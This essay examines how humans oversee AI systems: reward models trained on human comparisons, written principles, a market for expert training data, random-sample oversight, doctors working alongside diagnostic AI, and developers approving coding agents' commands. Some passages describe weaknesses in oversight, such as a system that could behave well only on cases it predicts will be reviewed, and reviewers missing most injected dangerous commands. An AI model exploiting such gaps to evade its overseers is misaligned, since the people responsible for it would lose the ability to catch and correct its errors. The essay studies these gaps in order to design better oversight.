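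More human data moves the turning point, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The best quality achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on what training can gain by only about 40 per cent. Taken literally, the theory implies that doubling the gain from there would require about eight billion trillion comparisons. The exact curve is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well, but on either curve each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

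A chatbot's quality can fall during training even while all the measurements that developers usually watch look good. Only a separate test would show the problem, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that developers often skip it or run it only at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements. So even if people are no longer needed to train the chatbot, they are still needed to check it.

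### Written principles and automatic tests

Developers have also found ways to use fewer human judgements in training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced people's judgements about harmful answers with a short list of written principles. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests according to one of these principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. People still wrote the principles and supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

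Using a model to judge answers makes new comparisons cheap, so developers can collect them throughout training. But that model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the answers, and collecting more of its comparisons won't reveal those shared mistakes.

Anthropic published a much fuller document, *Claude's new constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it in training. It replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why the company's Claude models should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Although people do less of the labelling, the models are still meant to let people correct them. The constitution generally gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

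For some tasks, a program can check the result without a model of human preferences. It can run code against a set of tests, or compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Training can then continue for as long as the developers can afford, with no reward model whose errors could distort it.

The tests can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers used to compare finished models. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that sell training data, a review of 138 of the problems found real faults in 59.4 per cent, and OpenAI stopped using the set. Training a model with equally faulty tests would reward wrong code and reject correct code.

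### What laboratories still buy

Most professional work has no test as clear as running a program. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars getting professionals to write down what counts as good work. One, whom it calls Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of the job. Hired through Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, she wrote requests that a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. A grading model can apply such a checklist to any number of new answers, which makes it more reusable than a single comparison.

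Lawyers can earn $400 an hour training AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 茄子 (2026) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and that about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build AI models. 茄子 names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the main customers.

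Mercor pays its contractors roughly two-thirds of its revenue, or about $410 million in those six months. It says some 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, which would make the average pay a little over $500 a week. Someone paid $400 an hour would earn that in less than an hour and a half, so that rate can't be typical unless most people work very little.

Mercor's figures show that leading laboratories were buying more human work from the company in 2026, well after AI feedback and automatic tests had become common. The figures cover only one supplier, and the laboratories also buy from competitors such as Scale AI and Surge AI.

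虎嗅网 reports that demand has moved from labels to whole tasks. Each task comes with a simulated workplace where a model can practise and a program or set of rules that checks the result. In China, a single record of how someone used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000. Buyers have also become stricter, testing whether the data improves their models and dropping suppliers whose data is messy. The older kind of work still exists, though. Katya's second job, for example, was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users.

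Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. The same article announces that Mercor has raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, so he has an obvious interest in the forecast. Mercor's plans are more cautious. It expects less than a third of its revenue to come from AI model companies by 2030, and in July it bought a company that designs simulated workplaces, which some researchers think could replace human feedback in certain areas.

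### Scaffolding or permanent work

There are two ways to read this history. In the first, a new system needs people only until it has learned the task, and then the company removes them, as OpenAI did with the contractors before the last step of InstructGPT's training.

The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri argue in *Ghost Work* (2019) that this process never ends. Whenever a machine takes over a task, companies use it for something more ambitious, where it again fails in ways that only people can fix. The companies then hire people to do that work, often on short contracts and out of customers' sight. Gray and Suri call this the paradox of automation's last mile.

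Facebook's assistant M is a good test of both views because Facebook meant its human workers to be temporary. M opened in 2015 in Messenger and accepted almost any request, from booking a restaurant to waiting on hold with customer service. Fortune (2015) reported that the company described M as artificial intelligence "trained and supervised by people". Contractors handled the requests that the software couldn't. They were meant to train a model that would eventually replace them, according to iMore's *R.I.P., personal assistant you probably never heard of*. Like the postal workers who type in addresses, they worked in both the decision loop and the learning loop.

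It didn't work out. Contractors answered requests around the clock for more than two years, and BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* reports that they drew pictures on demand and once had parrots sent to a rival news organisation. Best Practice AI's *Facebook shuts down its virtual assistant chabot experiment* repeats an estimate that M never automated more than 30 per cent of its work, but doesn't give its source. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* put the number of users at about 2,000, while Best Practice AI gives 10,000. If people handle seven requests in ten, a service with a million users needs 100 to 500 times as many staff as M did, and Facebook had well over a billion users. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018 and told CNNMoney, in *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), that it would apply what it had learned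 to other AI projects.

M is evidence against the scaffolding view as a plan for a particular product. Users could ask M for anything, and they did, so the software had no fixed task to finish learning. M is weaker evidence against the view in the long run, because language models have since taken over many requests of the kind that M's contractors handled by hand. This suggests that Facebook tried too early.

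What happened to the contractors seems to fit Gray and Suri's argument. Facebook offered them new roles while it was adding 4,000 content moderators to its existing 3,500, and moderation is human work that an automated platform creates. But BuzzFeed News doesn't report that any became moderators, and ITPro wrote that their new roles were unclear.

The market for training data supports Gray and Suri better than M does. Reward models learned to make the simple comparisons, and laboratories began paying lawyers to write checklists. But their argument is hard to disprove, because some new task will nearly always turn up. The amount of human work is a better test, and in the post office it has fallen steeply. If laboratories' spending on human data fell for several years while AI use grew, that would be good evidence for scaffolding. So far Mercor's revenue points the other way, although the figures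 cover only a few years of a boom.

Both views can also be right, because the work may last even if each worker's part in it is brief. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor told the group it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

### Asking a person about one case in a hundred

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, later one of InstructGPT's developers, proposed a middle course between keeping people in the loop and removing them. Each time the system has to make a decision, it predicts the verdict a person would give and acts on that prediction. It sends a small random share of cases to a real person, whose verdicts train the predictor. *Human in counterfactual loop*, Arbital's copy of Christiano's essay, uses 0.001 per cent as an example. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human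 Oversight* page lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for studying the proposal.

If a shop's chatbot decides 100,000 refund requests a month and the draw picks 1 per cent of them, an employee has 1,000 cases to review. At ten minutes each, that takes 167 hours, or about one full-time job. Reviewing every request with the same care would take about a hundred employees. Customers don't have to wait, because the chatbot acts on its prediction at once and the employee's verdict can arrive days later.

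Suppose the prediction matches the employee's verdict in 970 of the 1,000 cases. The shop then knows that the chatbot differs from the employee's judgement about 3 per cent of the time, or between 2 and 4 per cent allowing for chance. That is around 3,000 refunds a month, of which the employee sees only 30. Those 30 go into the training data, and if the same mistake keeps coming up, the predictor should learn to avoid it.

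This resembles the random audits of the cheque reader, except that Christiano makes the sample the main source of training. Developers usually collect labels, train a model and then put it to use, and the labels slowly go out of date. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that if the cases to label are drawn after the system has decided, and the system can't predict the draw, the labelled cases can't differ systematically from the unlabelled ones. A system that does well on the labelled cases must then do about equally well, on average, on the rest.

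That would have helped the chatbot with three possible answers. Once training had pushed it to give the worst answer 94 per cent of the time, that answer would have made up about 94 per cent of the sample, and people would have marked it down. A reward model trained only once, on old answers, never gets that correction.

People remain in the design because the predictor needs examples and because a person who gave a verdict once a century would forget how to do the job. A strong predictor could manage with very few examples by using other information about people. At Christiano's rate of 0.001 per cent, the shop's employee would review one refund a month. A weak predictor needs far more examples. It would try to follow the employee's preferences but make mistakes that the employee would have caught.

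The sample can easily miss rare errors, as in the bank's audits. If ten of the 100,000 decisions share a serious fault, the chance that the sample includes any of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent. On average, the first would take about ten months to turn up. A fault has to occur about 300 times before the sample is 95 per cent likely to include it.

The delay also matters. A shop can correct a wrong refund a week later, but it can't restore a customer's photographs after the chatbot has deleted them. A person would have to approve an action like that beforehand.

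The guarantee also disappears if the system can predict which cases a person will review, because it could then behave well only on those. Christiano acknowledged that any form of oversight fails if a capable system has both an incentive and an opportunity to cut people out. He proposed designing systems without that incentive, which random sampling alone doesn't ensure.

The design also doesn't correct the person's mistakes. Christiano expected people to judge better when they could spend hours on a case instead of seconds, which seems right for a complicated refund. But the employee sees only what the system supplies. If a forged receipt would fool the employee too, the prediction and the verdict will match, and the shop will record the case as a success.

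## Doctors and AI making diagnoses together

A hospital can combine doctors and a diagnostic AI in two ways. It can show the doctor the AI's answer and let the doctor override it, or it can have the AI score each case and use the score to determine which doctors read it and how many. Doctors often misjudge when the AI is wrong, so the first design may be less safe than it seems, even though a doctor decides every case. The second design got good results in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women.

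### One reader or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Radiologists are scarce and nearly all the women screened are healthy, so the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, but no woman got her result from the AI alone. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

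Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to AI-supported screening and half to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

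| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per woman, the reduced workload was about 1.12 readings per woman, so roughly 12 per cent of the mammograms went to a second reader.

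Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. Their rate was the trial's main test because screening could find more cancers and still miss more of the dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent higher than with standard screening. It was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly met this target, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

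Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her leads to needless treatment. MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show this either, because both kinds count as successes.

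MASAI also changed two things at once, the number of readers and the marks on the images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which radiologists working alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The marks may therefore explain some of the extra cancers found in MASAI, while the sorting reduced the workload.

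### Learning whom to rely on

MASAI's developers fixed the sorting rule in advance, whereas CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, learns its rule from past cases. CoDoC is a form of learning to defer, designed for hospitals that have bought an AI and can't retrain it.

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC needs three pieces of data for each past case: the AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease); the clinician's reading; and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC never processes the image itself. It uses these data to estimate how accurate the AI and the clinician are at each score, then assigns each new case to whichever is more accurate at that case's score. In practice, it accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician in between.

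This is hard to estimate because cancers are so rare. The training data for the British breast-screening version held 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so many different cut-offs can fit equally well. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) therefore smoothed the estimates, so that each one draws on cases with similar scores. They could also set how heavily missed cancers count against false alarms in CoDoC.

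They tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with the same radiologists, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
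| CoDoC with the same radiologists, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The AI alone was worse than the radiologists' joint decision on both measures, but it improved their results because it was more reliable on some cases. CoDoC also cut the radiologists' reading by about two-thirds. Dvijotham and Cemgil reported 25 per cent fewer false alarms, although the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about 20 per cent.

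For chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5 to 15 per cent with three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have brought a significant gain with the other two.

These results were all reconstructed from old records, in which radiologists had read every mammogram, including the easy ones. In a clinic that used CoDoC, they would see only the cases it deferred. Cancer is probably more common among those cases, and radiologists might read them differently. CoDoC would also clear some women without anyone looking at their images, which never happened in MASAI.

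### Heart sounds and a failing AI

MASAI and CoDoC both use a rule to set how much human attention a case gets. When a doctor sees the AI's answer and may override it, the doctor alone decides how much attention to give the case. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well 48 physicians made this decision as an AI got worse.

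The physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Schlicker and colleagues told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Higher than the AI's, lower than unaided physicians' |
| 3 | 50% | Higher than the AI's, lower than unaided physicians' |
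| 4 | 0% | 58% |

The physicians would have done better to copy the AI in the first block, but by the last block they would have done better without it. The AI was by then always wrong, and since there were only two possible answers, anyone who realised this could have got every recording right by choosing the opposite answer.

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly whether it had changed, 18 reported a decline.

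The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It differs from the complacency of safety drivers because a doctor can examine a case attentively and still defer to the machine. A common remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Half the physicians in the study had to do this and could then revise their answer. This did not help overall, and in the last block they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

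The physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it did so before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the figure of 96 per cent made physicians doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

That doubt was reasonable, given what they knew. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

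0.96 × 0.25 / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.89.

A physician who forms a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can tell when the two disagree, but not which is wrong. Even a careful physician will defer to a faulty AI if its reported accuracy is falsely high.

The study is small, and 18 of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. Schlicker and colleagues edited the AI's answers by hand and gave everyone the blocks in the same order. In the last block, they paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so we can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong answers. The physicians had no patient to examine. A real fault might be easier to catch with a patient in the room, or harder if it developed over months.

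### When two opinions are better than one

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. The doctor is right about 80 of them and the AI about 85. If the AI's 85 include all of the doctor's 80, no way of combining their diagnoses can get more than 85 right, because the doctor is never right when the AI is wrong.

Now suppose that their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
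|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 68 | 12 |
| Doctor wrong | 17 | 3 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 29 patients, and one of them is right each time. Someone who always knew which one was right would diagnose 97 patients correctly. Someone who tossed a coin to settle each disagreement would get 82.5 right on average (the 68 that both diagnose correctly, plus 14.5), fewer than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the doctor has to settle more than 17 of the 29 disagreements correctly, or more than 59 per cent.

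If the AI improves to 95, they disagree about 23 patients and the AI is right about 19. The doctor then has to settle more than 83 per cent of the disagreements correctly. Combining their answers therefore helps only if their errors differ and somebody can tell whose answer to trust, and the second condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Some of their errors do differ. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the AI gave its highest risk score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which the screening radiologists had not detected. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis.

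The largest review of such combinations, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), fits this arithmetic. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, not all of them medical, and measured effects using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 is usually considered medium-sized.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
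|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (compatible with no effect) |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one of the experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were 81 per cent accurate alone, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another task from the same experiment, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people were only 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at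 judging when to trust their own answer.

The review found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. In more than 95 per cent of the systems the person had the final say, so the review provides little evidence about designs like MASAI. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few results this could easily be due to chance.

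The review may also underestimate what people can learn. In most of the experiments, nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they had little way to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the person and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse (g = −0.31). This is a correlation across studies that also differ in other ways. None of them directly compared feedback with no feedback, and the gain with feedback could still be zero.

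Doctors often have to wait for feedback. A radiologist who overrules the AI and clears a mammogram may learn only two years later, if at all, that the woman had cancer. A hospital could instead show doctors the AI's past record. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 participants in which stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had done on similar cases did. This helped especially when the AI was confident and wrong, which is when the physicians in the heart-sound study most needed help.

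### Results with newer systems

Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's language models. In a later randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent scored by those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer trial found a larger benefit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI assisted physicians during simulated appointments. The physicians listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations with the AI (75 per cent) and in 78 of 120 without it (65 per cent). Live help may suit physicians better than a chatbot they have to consult separately, but the two trials differ in too many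 ways to be sure. The newer results also don't show whether the physicians improved on the AI's own answers.

Doctors can also rely on an AI too little. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that identified every case of severe narrowing of the heart's aortic valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent. Their diagnoses hardly changed when they had the AI's help, and the most experienced cardiologists changed theirs least. But they worked faster and agreed with one another more often.

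In another arrangement, the AI writes the first draft. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, describes a trial in which cardiologists checked draft reports of heart ultrasound scans without being able to tell whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI's reports were no worse than the human ones, within the trial's margin. Hiding the author is a good way to prevent both excessive trust and excessive suspicion, but cardiologists in a hospital that used the system every day would know that an AI had written the drafts.

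### Accountability and unusual patients

Besides average accuracy, two other reasons to keep a doctor are that someone has to be accountable for a diagnosis and that a patient may have a condition that was not in the AI's training data. Both reasons are good in principle and can be tested.

The heart-sound study offers a rough test of the doctor as a safeguard. When the AI was always wrong, the physicians still got 58 per cent of the recordings right, and without them the figure would have been zero. But when it was working well, they lowered accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent. If the AI fails completely for a share f of the time and otherwise works as in the first block, keeping the physician raises overall accuracy only when

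58 × f > 9 × (1 − f), which means f > 0.13.

On these figures, the AI would have to be completely broken about one day in eight. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and rests on one small study, so the exact number means little. Still, a hospital would find a fault of that size much sooner by checking a random sample of the AI's answers against confirmed diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can track results across many patients. Sánchez gives the example of an AI for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation showed how poor the AI was, which routine use had not revealed.

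Such checks don't help an individual patient with a rare condition. For that patient, the value of involving a doctor depends on what the doctor knows that the AI doesn't. A doctor who has examined the patient and read the history may see that the AI's suggestion makes no sense. A radiologist who has only the same image as the AI has less to add, and the heart-sound study tested a similar situation.

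Accountability doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that an AI's better average doesn't by itself create a legal duty to follow it. In that view, a duty would also depend on official approval, the hospital's endorsement, whether the AI suits the case and whether the doctor can interpret its answer. But a doctor who fears a lawsuit may follow the AI anyway. The hospital would then have someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, but no independent second opinion.

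Someone can be accountable for an AI's diagnoses without reading every image. Sánchez describes an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease and gives its result without a specialist checking it. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2 per cent of cases, correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of patients without the disease, and met the targets set for approval by the US regulator. The developer and the clinic can be held accountable for such a system if the law requires it.

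### Losing the skill

To catch an AI's mistakes, a doctor has to be able to make the diagnosis without it. Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they don't use applies to doctors too, and there is some evidence of this from colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI can highlight possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. In one randomized trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the AI, compared with 40.4 per cent when they didn't.

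In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had become used to such a system performed without it. According to Sánchez, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of unaided examinations after its use had become routine, a drop of about a fifth.

The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else about the clinics may have changed. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a warning sign, not proof. The study also doesn't show whether the loss is permanent. If the effect is real, it matters most when the AI is unavailable or misses a growth, because the doctor is then the only safeguard.

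Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's might preserve their skill, even though it did not improve accuracy in their experiment. It would also make each diagnosis slower. In colonoscopy, where the AI's marks appear as the doctor looks, a clinic could instead switch the AI off for a small random share of examinations. Doctors would get practice and the clinic would learn whether their unaided detection rate was falling, but they would miss some adenomas that the AI would have marked.

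## People who must approve the actions of software agents

Someone who supervises a software agent may have to make hundreds of decisions in one session, with a few seconds for each, while a physician using a diagnostic AI may spend several minutes on a case.

A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands, send messages or make payments. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programming.

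Suppose a developer asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent first lists the largest folders, which changes nothing and needs no permission. It then proposes a command to delete a folder called "old-backups". The program that runs the agent requires approval for deletions, so it pauses and shows the developer the command. If the developer allows it, the program deletes the folder. If the developer refuses, the agent receives the refusal and has to propose something else or stop.

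In a company, the person who started an agent may not be the right one to approve its actions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes a separate service that handles approval requests. The agent sends the service the proposed action, the state of the task and a confidence level. The service identifies who is responsible, such as a manager for a payment, contacts that person by chat or email, and returns the answer to the waiting agent.

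Developers must also choose which actions need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Fixed rules then block the most dangerous actions and allow the harmless ones, and a person decides the rest. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing tool that works roughly this way. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need permission to submit a computation or write files elsewhere.

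### What an approval teaches the agent

A model usually doesn't learn from an approval, which permits one action and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Clicking "don't ask again" changes a permission rule, but not the model.

Approvals become training data only if a company stores them and retrains the model on them. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, does something similar when it turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. It also used live data to train the model that suggests code as the user types. According to Cursor, the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and dismiss 49 instead of 70.

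Accepting a suggestion is probably a better label than approving a command, because the user has to work with the code afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Cheng and Cheng suggest that a company may be able to safely automate similar actions that people repeatedly approve, but this is true only if those people were reading the requests.

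### Four hours for each harmful action

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each check takes 15 seconds, a reviewer spends

1,000 × 15 seconds = 15,000 seconds,

or 4 hours and 10 minutes, for every harmful action that comes up. At 60 dollars an hour, each check costs 25 cents. By the bank's rule for cheques, checking everything is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than 250 dollars of damage on average, and that assumes a reviewer who never misses one.

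Real reviewers miss most harmful actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the reviewer in the example would need about 31 hours of checking for each harmful action stopped, and at 5 per cent, 83 hours.

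Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The company's figures imply these totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the commands by itself. Adding the testers would have raised this to 89.6 per cent, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still missed 11 per cent.

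The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real database. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. But more careful reviewers could catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and still catch fewer than auto mode.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

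### How users respond to the requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic thinks many users approve requests without reading them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful. The experiment with the testers is much better evidence for Anthropic's view.

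Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules allow any command that runs through a programming language such as Python, which in practice means almost anything. OpenAI found the same habit in a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic.

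Experienced users are less likely to approve each step. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 per cent of its steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They have moved from being in the loop to being on it, so they must notice problems themselves.

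Users also can't judge some requests from what appears on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let actions run automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request wasn't informative enough (a few reports involved both). For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever is in that script without being shown its contents.

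### Why longer tasks make checking costlier

Agents now work on much longer tasks than they did when developers designed these approval steps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their measure, the "time horizon", is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

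If an agent asks permission once for every minute a task would take a person, a one-hour task produces 60 requests, which take 15 minutes to check. A 27-hour task produces 1,620 requests, which take 6 hours and 45 minutes. The reviewer would reach the fiftieth request only 3 per cent of the way through the longer task, and after that point the testers caught only one dangerous command in 20. The agent might work much faster than a person, so it could spend most of its time waiting for approval.

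Requests for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to do tasks of eight hours or more increased nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web's report on an OpenAI paper. In March, Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users couldn't start a large task and walk away if they had to approve every file change and command. Both companies now offer a mode in which a second AI handles most approval requests.

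A model's time horizon is the task length at which it still fails half the time, so someone has to check the finished work even if nobody approves the steps. A long time horizon is also no evidence that individual actions are safe.

### How an agent's design weakens its overseer

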